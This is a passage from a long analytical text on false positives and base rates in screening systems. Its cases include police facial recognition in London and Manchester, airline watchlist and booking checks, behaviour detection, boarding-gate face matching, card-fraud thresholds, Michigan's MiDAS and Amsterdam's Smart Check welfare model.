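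Precision can be measured only if someone finds out who each flagged person was. In the Met's early trials, officers never identified 20 of the 42 people flagged. They lost one person in Romford partly because the description, a black coat with a fur hood, could have fit many people on the coldest day of the winter. Officers later decided that the match had been wrong, but Fussey and Murray still counted it as an alert that officers had accepted.

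An arrest does not prove that a match was correct either. In Soho, officers stopped someone because of a false match, then arrested them after discovering they were wanted for an offence that did not qualify for the watchlist. Two of the eight correct matches relied on out-of-date entries. One person was no longer wanted. The other said the courts had already dealt with the listed offence, and police arrested them for a lesser one. The software had recognised both faces correctly, so the errors were in the watchlist. A count of false matches will not include these errors, even though a person stopped because of an old entry may be as inconvenienced as one stopped because of a false match.

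Big Brother Watch says its observers have seen people trigger an alert and walk on without being stopped, and that the Metropolitan Police sometimes recorded these matches as correct. The force's 2026 register now has separate columns for confirmed and unconfirmed alerts. It lists 49 unconfirmed alerts as true and none as false.

That pattern is surprising because officers in the early trials rejected 16 of 42 matches on sight. The new software makes fewer obvious mistakes, and officers may record a match they reject on sight as a confirmed false alert. But if nobody checked the person's identity, a "true" alert is only the officer's opinion. Greater Manchester Police uses similar columns, and two of its 15 alerts on 12 December 2025 were unconfirmed, so its record of no false alerts also depends partly on opinion.

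Some rows of the Met's register do not add up.

| Date and place | Total alerts | Alerts in the four categories | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May, King's Cross | 3 | 0 | 3 arrests |
| 13 July, Streatham | 6 | 4 | 4 arrests, 2 with no action |
| 4 August, Marble Arch | 7 | 6 | 4 arrests, 2 other outcomes, 1 with no action |
| 29 September, Bromley | 7 | 0 | 4 arrests, 3 with no action |

These rows contain the 13 unclassified alerts mentioned earlier. In two other rows, the categories add up to one more alert than the total. In one of them, for Catford on 10 September, the extra alert is a false one. The register also gives the false alert rate for Uxbridge on 1 October as 0.00008%, but one false alert among 12,308 faces is 0.008%.

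These are probably clerical mistakes, and most of them would hardly matter if false alerts were common. But with only 17 false alerts, a few misclassifications can change the result. If all the unconfirmed and uncategorised alerts were false, the false positive rate would be about one in 59,000 faces instead of one in 273,000. That assumption is extreme, but it produces a much wider range than chance alone.

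### Converting test precision to a real crowd

A vendor may test a system on equal numbers of targets and non-targets and publish the precision. That figure applies only to crowds in which half the people are targets. To convert it, a buyer can turn the precision into odds and adjust for the difference in base rates:

odds in use = odds in the test × (base-rate odds in use / base-rate odds in the test)

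For example, with a threshold of 55 and a list of 18,000, Corsight's recall is 89% and its expected FPIR is one in 5,700. In a test with equal numbers of passes by listed and unlisted people, there would be about 5,070 correct alerts for each wrong one, a precision of 99.98%. If one passer-by in 10,000 is on the list, the base-rate odds fall from 1 to 1/9,999, so the odds that an alert is correct fall to about 0.51 and precision falls to 34%. At the earlier estimate of one listed person in 1,300 for London's crowds, precision would be about 80%.

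Rounding makes the published figure much less useful. If the vendor had written "over 99.9%", the buyer could conclude only that precision at a base rate of one in 10,000 is at least 9%. Reporting recall and the false positive rate separately would avoid this problem.

The 34% precision estimate is also uncertain because it relies on seven false alerts from three people. Precision would be 20% if the true FPIR were twice the estimated rate, and 50% if it were half. The calculation also assumes that the test conditions resemble those where the operator will use the system. Changes in lighting, camera position or crowd make-up can alter both error rates.

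### What operators should publish

An outsider can check an operator's claims, and work out what the system would do elsewhere, with the following figures:

- The number of people or passes screened, which of the two it is, and the software version, threshold and number of watchlist images for each deployment.
- The number of alerts that were confirmed correct, confirmed wrong, rejected on sight and never resolved. These should add up to the total.
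- False alerts as a share of all alerts and as a share of people screened, with an interval for each.
- Recall from a test with volunteers at the same threshold, together with the number of people and passes, the sites and the age of the reference photographs.
- The make-up by group of the people wrongly flagged, the crowd and the watchlist.
- The number of people stopped by mistake, with false matches and out-of-date list entries counted separately.

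The Met's register already covers most of the first two items. The volunteer test is the most expensive addition, but an operator needs to repeat it only when the software, threshold or type of site changes. The operator of a system without a watchlist, such as a fraud detector, should report the same figures except those about the list, and should also explain how it decided which cases were really fraud.

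## Screening at airports and borders

The figures recommended above are rarely all available for an airport or border system, but official records allow a comparison of four designs. Secure Flight matches passengers' details against terrorist watchlists. European police units check airline bookings against databases and suspicious travel patterns. Behaviour detection officers in US airports watched passengers for signs of bad intentions. Face recognition at the boarding gate checks that each person is booked on the flight.

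### Matching names to terrorist watchlists

A face search goes wrong when two people look alike, and a name search when two people have the same or similar names. A system that accepted only exact spellings would miss many listed people, since an Arabic or Russian name can have several spellings in English. Accepting similar spellings flags more innocent travellers. Name searches also flag the same innocent people repeatedly, because someone who shares a name with a listed person will match on every trip.

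Checking dates of birth can remove most of these matches. Suppose 1,000 travellers share a name with someone on the list. If their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, each has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of sharing the listed person's exact date, so usually no false match will remain. If the watchlist gives only a year of birth, about 17 of the 1,000 will still match. Gender helps much less, because most first names already indicate it.

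US airlines used to check passengers against watchlists. TSA took over between January 2009 and November 2010 with Secure Flight, which matches passengers by full name, date of birth and gender. TSA's published rate is one confirmed match per 120,000 passengers, so even a few namesakes in a group that size would outnumber the real matches. If the system wrongly matched one passenger in 10,000, a billion passengers would produce 100,000 false matches and about 8,300 correct ones, so 92% of matches would be wrong. For most matches to be correct, the system must wrongly match fewer than about one passenger in 120,000.

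It is hard to check whether Secure Flight achieves this. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress, and GAO's *Secure Flight* (2014) found that TSA had no measure of how often the system made matching errors and lacked timely, reliable information on the errors it knew about. The public version omits details that the government considers sensitive about the watchlists and the system's ability to identify the right people.

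TSA has a remedy for repeated false matches. Papers, Please!, a blog about travel surveillance, quotes GAO's description of a second automated step, which compares every potential match with a "Cleared List" of people who have proved through a redress process that they are not the listed person. This works because someone who shares a listed person's name will predictably match again. But it helps only people who have applied, usually after at least one bad experience.

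Secure Flight can also miss people, since it relies on the details that passengers give when they book. GAO warned in 2009 that a listed person could book under another identity and carry a matching forged document. Between 2012 and 2014, checkpoint staff sometimes made mistakes carrying out Secure Flight's instructions, so even a correct match could have no effect.

The programme now does more than search lists. After a failed attack on a flight to the United States in December 2009, TSA added rules that select passengers for closer screening even if they are on no watchlist. It also began to identify low-risk passengers, partly from lists of approved travellers, and give them quicker checks. A false match with one of these lists is a security risk rather than an inconvenience, because it gives a stranger lighter screening.

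GAO now describes three subsets of the terrorist watchlist: the No Fly List, the Selectee List and an Expanded Selectee List. HSToday, a homeland security news site, reports that in March 2025 GAO made 24 recommendations to seven federal agencies on problems the watchlist causes for individuals, including Americans mistaken for someone on it.

### Checking airline bookings in the European Union

The EU's passenger name record (PNR) directive of 2016 requires airlines to send booking records to a national police unit. The records include names, routes, payment details and baggage, and usually arrive one or two days before departure. The unit's software checks them against police databases of wanted people and objects, and against rules that describe suspicious travel.

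The European Commission (2020) gives examples of such rules in a review of the directive. A rule might flag a passenger who booked through a travel agency that traffickers use, chose a longer and more expensive route than a tourist would, or has luggage that doesn't suit the length of the trip. Some units first test new rules on old bookings. National authorities say these rules have led to the arrest of people previously unknown to the police.

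Staff must review every match by hand before anyone acts on it. In 2019 the software flagged 0.59% of passengers across the EU and the units passed on 0.11% after review, so reviewers rejected about 81% of matches. In 2018 the software flagged 0.25% and the units passed on 0.04%, a rejection rate of about 84%.

The Court of Justice of the European Union relied on this document in its 2022 judgment in Case C-817/19, but wrote that "at least five out of six" matches had proved incorrect in 2018 and 2019. Five out of six is 83%, which fits 2018 but is slightly too high for 2019, even allowing for rounding. "More than four out of five" would have been correct for both years.

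The rejected matches in 2019 amount to 0.48% of passengers, or about one in 210. That is roughly 1,300 times the rate of false alerts per face in London in 2026. But the two errors have very different consequences, because most of these passengers would never know that an official had read their booking.

Austria's first results were much worse. The digital rights group epicenter.works, which campaigns against the directive, reports in *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR* that Austria's unit received 7.6 million records in its first few months and had about 490 matches a day. The unit confirmed 51 matches in total, probably about one in 700 to 1,000. The group blames a mathematical problem that "cannot be avoided, even with improved accuracy", but later German figures are evidence against that claim.

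#### The German figures

The numbers for 2019 and 2020 come from *Passenger data at German police many matches but far fewer hits* (2021). Those for 2024 and 2025 come from government replies to members of parliament, which the Bundestag published as *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026).

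| Year | Flagged by software | Upheld by reviewers | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 111,588 | 1,960 | 98% |
| 2020 | 78,179 | 5,347 | 93% |
| 2024 | 214,240 | 89,982 | 58% |
| 2025 | 247,042 | 100,406 | 59% |

As in any name search, the early errors occurred because many names were similar and bookings often lacked a date of birth. Part of the later improvement may come from a change in counting, since the recent figures combine repeated matches for the same passenger and flight into one case.

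The type of alert probably matters more. In 2025, 76,204 of the cases that reviewers upheld came from property alerts, which concern objects rather than wanted people. If many of these objects are stolen passports, the software can match a unique document number instead of a name. If reviewers upheld every property match, they rejected 86% of all other cases, which is no better than the EU figures for 2018 and 2019. If they rejected some property matches, they rejected less than 86% of the other cases.

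An upheld match doesn't always lead to a meeting with the passenger, since some people book a flight and never take it. In 2025 officers met and identified the person sought in 12,819 cases, about one for every 13,800 passengers. The largest group was the 5,408 people whom police had marked for an open check. Another 1,556 were wanted for arrest, or about one passenger in 114,000. The government has no figures on what came of the property alerts.

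Travel-pattern rules produced only 4,615 of the 247,042 cases in 2025, or less than 2%. Germany had 83 of these rules in use in October 2025, most of them for the federal police and customs. The government does not separately report how many of the 4,615 cases reviewers upheld. The German statistics therefore provide good evidence about list searches but almost none about the accuracy of profiling, the part that worries critics most.

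#### What the Court required

A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, had challenged the directive. The Court found that checking every passenger continuously, without prior suspicion, was a serious interference with privacy. It still upheld the directive, provided that governments limit its use to what is strictly necessary.

The judges accepted that false positives were "fairly substantial" and that the system could also miss people. They reasoned that these errors limit its usefulness but do not make it unsuitable for fighting terrorism and serious crime, since it had already identified some dangerous passengers. Its suitability depends essentially on the human review that follows. The judgment thus treats the software as the first stage of screening and does not require most of its matches to be correct.

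According to eucrim's *Spotlight CJEU*, the Court barred police units from using self-learning systems for the automated checks, and it lets governments that face no terrorist threat screen flights within the EU only on selected routes, travel patterns or airports. The legal analysis *A Directive altered beyond recognition* adds that reviewers need clear and objective criteria, and that the Court cut the normal storage period from five years to six months. The Court also seems to have given people a right to learn enough about a match to decide whether to challenge it in court.

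*Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022), by European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, called the outcome regrettable. The objection to relying on review has some force even if one accepts the Court's reasoning, because a reviewer can remove a false match but cannot find a passenger the software missed. The German figures also show only how often reviewers reject a match, not how often they are right.

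The six-month limit has had a clear effect, as Germany deleted 586 million records that reached it in 2025. The limit on flights within the EU seems to have had less effect. By the end of 2025 Germany was processing every incoming route from other EU countries and 235 outgoing ones, although the government says it selects these flights by assessing their risk. The number of passengers screened rose by 15% in a year, to 177 million, and the number of rejected cases rose by 18%.

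### Watching passengers' behaviour

Under TSA's Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), airport officers looked for behaviour that might show stress, fear or deception, without using a watchlist. They sent some passengers for questioning and a closer search.

A reader's comment on Schneier's 2012 essay about criminal intent screening quotes GAO's figures for fiscal year 2010. SPOT officers selected about 50,000 passengers for extra screening and referred about 3,600 cases to the police. TSA did not know whether the programme had ever led to the arrest of a terrorist. The reader concluded that SPOT had "a 0% terrorist detection rate with a 100% false positive rate".

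Both parts of that conclusion misuse the terms. If none of the 50,000 was a terrorist, 100% of the alerts were false, but the false positive rate was tiny. About 638 million people flew with US airlines in 2011, so if officers had watched that many, they would have selected only one in 12,800. The rate among people they actually watched must have been higher, but far below 100%. Recall is unknown, because the figures don't include how many terrorists, if any, walked past the officers.

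However low the false positive rate, behavioural screening helps only if officers flag terrorists more often than everyone else. GAO's 2013 review of SPOT found that the available evidence did not show that behavioural signs could identify people who threatened aviation. It cited reviews of more than 400 studies in which people detected deception from behaviour no better than chance, or only slightly better. If someone correctly judged 55% of liars and 55% of truthful people, their judgement that a person was lying would multiply the odds of it by only about 1.2.

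The 3,600 police referrals are weak evidence for SPOT for the same reason. A closer search of 50,000 passengers chosen at random would also uncover some offences, so a fair test has to compare the two groups. The Department of Homeland Security published such a comparison in 2011, but GAO found that it did not show the method worked, because the data were unreliable and the study had other weaknesses. GAO recommended limiting the programme's funding until TSA had better evidence. By 2017 TSA had moved its specialist behaviour detection officers into ordinary screening jobs.

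The department also tried to automate the idea in a project called FAST. According to an essay that Schneier quoted, the first field tests reportedly achieved 70% accuracy, although it was unclear what the figure measured. If FAST correctly classified 70% of terrorists and 70% of everyone else, an alert would multiply the odds that someone was a terrorist by 2.3, and about 300,000 of every million innocent people would set one off.

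### Matching faces at the boarding gate

At a boarding gate, the software compares each traveller with photographs of the people on the airline's passenger list, so most travellers are expected to match. This gallery holds a few hundred people. A match lets the traveller board without showing a boarding pass, and in the United States it can also record that a visa holder has left the country.

NIST tested this design with real border photographs. Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, simulated 567 departing flights with 420 passengers each. The gallery contained photographs from earlier arrivals in the United States, and the search images came from departures. Passengers on each simulated flight had travel documents from the same part of the world, which probably made look-alikes more common. The researchers set the threshold so that one in 3,333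 people not on the flight would match a passenger.

With a gallery of 420, a false match rate of about one in 1.4 million comparisons is enough for this. The London police cameras had about one false alert per 4.9 billion comparisons in 2026, a rate roughly 3,500 times lower. A short list therefore allows a much looser threshold, which misses fewer people. If Manchester's police had used the gate's false match rate at the city's airport with their list of about 9,200, they could have expected about 80 false alerts on the first day.

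The next table shows the share of travellers whom four of the algorithms failed to match.

| Algorithm | 420 people, several photos each where available | 420 people, one photo each | 42,000 people, one photo each |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionLabs (2021) | 0.02% | 0.13% | 0.61% |
| IDEMIA (2021) | 0.02% | 0.15% | 0.49% |
| NEC (October 2018) | 0.99% | 1.29% | 1.78% |
| Neurotechnology (2019) | 1.02% | 2.02% | 31.93% |

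The gallery of 42,000 represents a central security checkpoint that serves many flights. Most good algorithms lost little accuracy when the gallery became 100 times larger, though the share of misses often tripled. The Neurotechnology version went from missing one traveller in 50 to missing nearly one in three. With one photograph per person, the VisionLabs software missed no one on 428 of the 567 flights. With an average of six photographs per person, it missed no one on 545.

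These estimates come from stored images. Grother and colleagues could not measure how often a camera fails to take a picture, and some travellers have no earlier photograph for the gallery. When Grother visited airports in June 2019, some cameras triggered only after a passenger stepped away and came back.

#### Who bears the errors

A legitimate passenger whom a gate camera fails to recognise has to show documents to the airline's staff, whereas someone a street camera fails to recognise walks on undisturbed. If the passenger holds a visa, the system will record the departure only from the airline's passenger list, and the authorities may later ask whether the person overstayed.

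False matches at the gate are very rare because almost everyone there is on the flight. If one person in 1,000 were at the wrong gate, the system would wrongly accept about one person in every 3.3 million screened. Such an error could let a stowaway board, or make the system record the wrong person as having left the country, though airlines usually also count their passengers.

The base-rate problem also affects rejections. Suppose 100,000 people come to the gates and 100 of them are not on the flight. The VisionLabs software would reject nearly all of those 100, but also about 130 legitimate passengers (0.13% of 99,900), so more than half of its rejections would be mistakes. With the 2018 NEC software, 93% of rejections would be mistakes. Staff who treated every rejected passenger as an impostor would usually be wrong, even with software that recognises over 98% of travellers.

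### Police cameras at Manchester Airport and Holyhead

Police can also use watchlist cameras in airports and ports, where almost no one who passes is on the list. Greater Manchester Police placed cameras at Manchester Airport on two days in January 2026.

| Date | Watchlist | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January | 9,169 | 12,113 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 January | 9,257 | 13,603 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

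The force's lists of about 9,000 people had produced one alert per 2,400 faces in the city centre in late 2025. At that rate, the airport cameras should have raised about 11 alerts, so the shortfall is probably not due to chance. Many air travellers come from outside the force's area, and wanted people may avoid airports.

The lack of false alerts is less informative, because at London's false match rate the chance of a false alert among 25,716 faces would have been only about 5%. The result shows that the software was not bad, but two days were far too short to show how good it was.

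The Home Office tried a different list at the port of Holyhead in Wales, where ferries arrive from Dublin. Its assessment before the trial said the aim was to find people entering the country in breach of a deportation order. Its *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025 (accessible)* (2026) lists 1,942 entries on the watchlist for the first deployment and 4,867 for a later one, both at a threshold of 0.64. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK POC of live facial recognition for immigration* reports that about 7,500 faces were scanned in eight deployments, with two interventions, one arrest and no false alerts.

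The trial aimed for a false alert rate of 0.1%, which would have meant seven or eight false alerts. At that rate, the chance of seeing none would have been only about 1 in 1,800, so the software almost certainly met the target. But by the rule of three, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 2,500, about 100 times London's rate in 2026.

The correct alerts are harder to defend as value for money. The operation cost £50,000, according to The Detail's *Irish officials warned before mass facial recognition scans on Dublin–Holyhead route*, and led to one arrest. The Home Office returned for three days in February 2026 with a list of 6,535 suspected immigration offenders. The Detail's *Dublin-Holyhead facial recognition trial scans thousands but finds no matches* reports that the cameras scanned thousands of passengers and matched none to the list. Officers arrested two people,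 neither of whom had matched the watchlist.

### The designs side by side

The base rates below count only confirmed matches, so they are too low if a system misses many targets.

| Design | List size | Base rate | Share of alerts that are wrong | Cost of a wrong alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Flight | Sensitive | About 1 in 120,000 passengers | TSA had no measure in 2014 | Delay, a closer search or refusal to board |
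| German booking checks, 2025 | Several police databases and about 80 travel patterns | About 1 in 1,800 passengers | 59% at the first stage | An official reads the booking |
| SPOT, 2010 | None | Unknown | Possibly all, if the target is terrorists | Questions and a closer search |
| Gate matching | About 420 | Nearly everyone | Very few matches, but possibly most rejections | A document check for a rejected passenger |
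| Police cameras, Manchester Airport and Holyhead (November 2025) | 1,900 to 9,300 | About 1 in 8,000 faces | None recorded | A police stop |

German reviewers rejected about 400 cases a day in 2025, far more than the number of false alerts from any police camera. They resolved most of these errors at a desk, without stopping the traveller, whereas each of SPOT's 50,000 selections a year led to extra screening at the airport. SPOT therefore probably inconvenienced more innocent travellers than the German system, even though it raised only about a fifth as many alerts.

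## Screening payments and benefit claims for fraud

Banks lose money both when they miss a fraud and when they block a genuine payment, so they can put a price on a wrong alert, which border agencies rarely do. A missed fraud costs roughly the amount stolen, while a wrong block takes up staff time and may drive away a customer.

### Setting the threshold by money

A fraud model represents each payment as a list of numbers that encode details such as the amount and the terminal that took the card. It learns from past payments which combinations tended to be fraudulent, and gives every new payment a score. If the developers have calibrated the model well, the score is the probability, p, that the payment is fraudulent, so about 5% of payments that score 5% are fraudulent.

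Let C_FN be the cost of missing a fraud and C_FP the cost of a wrong alert. Flagging a payment prevents an expected loss of p × C_FN, but there is a chance of 1 − p that the customer is honest and the bank pays C_FP for nothing. The bank should therefore flag the payment when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

This formula is the earlier rule for when alerts are worth following up, written as a probability instead of odds. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies it to computer security alerts. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is a 1/11, or 9.1%, probability of an attack.

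The threshold should also fall as payments get larger. If a wrong block costs €10 and a missed fraud costs the full payment, the bank should flag a €10 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds 50%, but a €1,000 payment when it exceeds 1%.

*FraudFox* (2026) adds the cost of an investigation, which the company pays whether or not the order is fraudulent. It describes multiplying the price by the probability of fraud as "straightforward (but wrong)". Suppose an investigation costs €5 and a false alarm costs another €10. A €500 order with a 2% chance of fraud and a €12.50 order with an 80% chance both have an expected loss of €10. Checking the large order costs €14.80 on average, because the customer is almost certainly honest. Checking the small one costs €7, which is less than the expected loss, so only the small order is worth checking.

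The best threshold for flagging a payment depends on the relative costs of missed frauds and false alarms, and people disagree about those costs. *SecureBank* (2025) assumes for its experiments that a missed fraud costs as much as 50 false alarms, but notes that this is not an estimate for real banks. With the best threshold for that ratio, its model caught 85 of 98 frauds and raised 34 false alarms. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) instead weights a wrongly declined payment 13 times as heavily as a missed fraud, since an insulted customer may take years of business elsewhere. The first ratio means flagging payments with an estimated fraud probability above 2%, and the second raises that threshold to 93%.

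### A worked example with card payments

Researchers often test fraud models on a public dataset of 284,807 European card payments, of which 492, or about 0.17%, were fraudulent. The next table shows how three illustrative thresholds would perform on that many payments if each missed fraud cost €100.

| | Loose | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
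| Frauds caught | 443 | 394 | 295 |
| Wrong alerts | 2,843 | 284 | 28 |
| Precision | 13% | 58% | 91% |
| Total cost if a wrong alert costs €1 | €7,743 | €10,084 | €19,728 |
| Total cost if a wrong alert costs €20 | €61,760 | €15,480 | €20,260 |
| Total cost if a wrong alert costs €200 | €573,500 | €66,600 | €25,300 |

The loose threshold is cheapest when a wrong alert costs €1, even though 87% of its alerts are wrong. The middle threshold is cheapest at €20, and the strict one is cheapest at €200. A bank that insisted on 91% precision when a wrong alert costs €1 would lose more than twice as much money as it would with the loose threshold.

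As with police figures, the precision published for a fraud model depends on the base rate in the test data. *Topological Fraud Detection* set its model's threshold to keep false positives under a limit. The model caught 1,141 frauds, missed 2,923 and raised 190 false alarms, for a precision of 86%, a recall of 28% and a false positive rate of 0.167%. But 3.4% of the payments in that test were fraudulent, about 20 times the share in the European dataset. At the European base rate, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of only about 23%.

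A model can also rank payments almost perfectly and still produce mostly wrong alerts. *PixSim* (2026) simulates fraud in an instant-payment system where analysts can check only a limited number of cases. Precision, the share of alerts that concerned a real victim's transfer, was about 6%. Removing payment amounts from the model's inputs left it at about 6%, with an accuracy index (the measure used earlier for polygraphs) of 0.994. Removing the statistics drawn from the payment system's directory instead cut precision to 2.8%, but the index was still 0.992. The index averages over all possible thresholds, most of which would flag far more payments than analysts could check.

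### Why card fraud screening tolerates wrong alerts

A bank that doubts a card payment can text the customer to ask whether they made it. An honest customer loses a minute or so and can try the payment again, and the bank learns at once that the alert was wrong.

Notifications seem to help victims notice fraud sooner. In a survey of card fraud victims, *Detection and Impact of Debit/Credit Card Fraud* (2024) found that 37 of the 53 people who discovered the fraud through a notification did so within an hour. So did 29 of the 75 who discovered it from a statement, though that number may be too high because some people may have misread the question. The survey covered only real frauds, so it doesn't show how quickly people clear up false alarms.

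Fraud that the software misses takes longer to surface. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the delay in a working system and found that only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. Most were blocked within a week to ten days, which is slow for stopping a thief but fast for getting data to train a model.

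*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system that takes a weighted average of the scores from two models. One model trains on recent alerts that investigators have checked, which helps it keep up with changing tactics. The other trains on older payments whose status has had time to become clear. These include frauds that raised no alert, which would be missing from the training data if the system learned only from its own alerts.

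Even cheap follow-up can cost more than it saves when payments are very small. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) studies payments by AI agents, with a median of $0.007. If a human review costs $1, running the detector on the test payments costs $138, including $123 for reviews, and protects $18. Even at ten cents a review, the detector costs more than the payments it protects. Reviewers would have to examine an agent once suspicious evidence had built up, rather than check each payment. When the typical payment is above about $0.50, missed fraud costs more than review, as in ordinary card screening.

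### Money-laundering alerts

Banks also screen payments for signs of money laundering. When staff think an alert is justified, British law requires the bank to send the authorities a suspicious activity report. The bank can't simply ask the customer for an explanation, because tipping off a suspect can be an offence. It also rarely learns what happened to the report.

The bank's best evidence that an alert was correct is therefore its own staff's decision to report it. A model trained on those decisions will imitate the staff, including their mistakes. The share of alerts that become reports also doesn't measure precision, because a report is only a suspicion.

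*Third Party Data Gathering* (2023), from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), gives outcomes for one unusual group of suspicious activity reports. In 2017, a bank searched for benefit recipients who seemed to have too much in savings or to have spent too long abroad, and reported 549 accounts to DWP. Of these, 176 concerned the savings rule and 58 the rule on time abroad. DWP reached what it calls a positive outcome, which ranged from correcting the claim to prosecution, in 58% of the savings cases and 66% of the cases about time abroad.

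That is about 140 cases, or 26% of all 549 accounts, if the other 315 produced no results. That assumption is probably right, because staff first set aside cases that looked unlikely to succeed. But these reports concerned clear benefit rules that the department could check against its own records, so they are a poor guide to how many ordinary money-laundering reports produce results.

### Michigan's MiDAS

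Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find fraudulent benefit claims. According to Government Technology, the system ran without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015 and decided cases dating back to 2007. A wrong alert could become an official finding of fraud before anyone had looked at it.

The state later reviewed the findings in two batches. The first count comes from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), and the second from the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

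| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Overturned | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Computer with some staff involvement, up to May 2017 | 14,454 of about 28,000 | 6,872 | 47.5% |

People often apply the 93% to all of MiDAS's findings. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), for example, reported in its headline that 93% of the state's fraud findings were wrong, although the state had made 53,633 findings in the period and reviewed fewer than half. Associated Press (2017) correctly applied the figure to cases the computer had decided alone. If the unreviewed cases with staff involvement were wrong as often as the reviewed ones, MiDAS wrongly accused about 34,000 people in total. University of Michigan (2024) gives the number as about 40,000.

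Nearly half of the findings that involved staff were also wrong, so some human involvement was not enough. The error rate was lower where staff were involved, but they may have handled different kinds of cases, so the difference doesn't prove that they removed half of the mistakes.

Many of the errors came from averaging a claimant's quarterly wages, which the agency had done in 72% of the reversals in cases with staff involvement. Someone who earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter and then lost their job would appear to have earned about $460 in each of its 13 weeks, including the weeks they claimed benefits. Northern Express describes a claimant who was paid every two weeks and reported half of each payment as weekly income. Her employer reported the actual weekly figures, which did not match hers. MiDAS classified the discrepancy as fraud, and it took her a year and a half to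 clear her name.

A rule that treats mismatched wages as fraud will wrongly flag nearly everyone with the same pay pattern, whereas a false face match can come from a chance resemblance between two people. Raising the threshold will not help much if the wage figures are wrong. Checking a few hundred cases before launch would probably have revealed the problem.

Michigan's unemployment agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. By August 2017, it was refunding more than $20.8 million (State of Michigan, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). Claimants who sued waited nearly nine years for a further $20 million settlement.

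### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried much harder to avoid such harm. Its Smart Check model scored applications for welfare, and a high score led to an investigation rather than a rejection. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee checked whether a flagged case was worth investigating, another investigated, and a third made the decision. But an investigation was itself a burden, because officials could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, and payments could be late.

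More than half of Amsterdam's existing welfare investigations found no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors by using Smart Check, a model trained on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, including assets, past benefits and the number of addresses on file, but not gender, nationality or age.

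Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* examines the algorithm's code and results. The city calculated the results on its own computers to protect applicants' privacy. The first version flagged people who scored above 0.56. The table shows its results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
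| Share of applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False share of alerts | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants in the first three rows and against Dutch applicants in the last, and both descriptions are accurate. The rates imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data deserved investigation, against 47% of the Dutch. When base rates differ like this, Bayes' rule prevents an imperfect model from giving both groups the same recall, false positive rate and precision. A more accurate model can still narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict when it argues that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

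The city chose to equalise the share of applicants wrongly flagged in each group, so that needless investigations would fall equally on all groups. It did this by changing how much weight the model gave to past cases. Justified investigations counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if the nationality was Western, and unjustified investigations were weighted the opposite way. In tests, this nearly removed the gap between the groups.

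#### The pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at choosing whom to investigate. The bias also reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men.

Lighthouse Reports blames the excess flags on a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases were labelled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. If 7% of applicants deserved investigation and the first model's error rates for Dutch applicants stayed the same, 89% of its alerts would be wrong instead of 40%. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but the threshold does not explain why the bias reversed.

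Part of the reversal could be chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model had the same 15% chance of wrongly flagging a man or a woman, then in about one such pilot in ten it would still wrongly flag one sex at least 22% more often than the other. The pilot was too small to show convincingly that the model was biased against women, or that it was fair.

The project manager wanted another 12 months of testing, but the city official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot in November 2023. The official later said it would have been very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultancy.

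A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had objected to Smart Check from the start, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. One of the data scientists who worked on it pointed out that the city had gone back to using caseworkers, who in its own tests were more likely to wrongly investigate women and Dutch people. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council, agreed that the old process was discriminatory. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether people are biased than about whether to automate a system that investigates so many applicants needlessly.

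### Bank account checks in the United Kingdom

The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act, a British law of December 2025, lets the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) require banks to search for benefit recipients who may be breaking the rules. DWP's *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices* (2026) covers Universal Credit, Pension Credit and Employment and Support Allowance. The department sends each bank a criterion, such as savings above £16,000, the usual limit for Universal Credit. The bank applies it to every account that receives one of the benefits and to the holder's other accounts.

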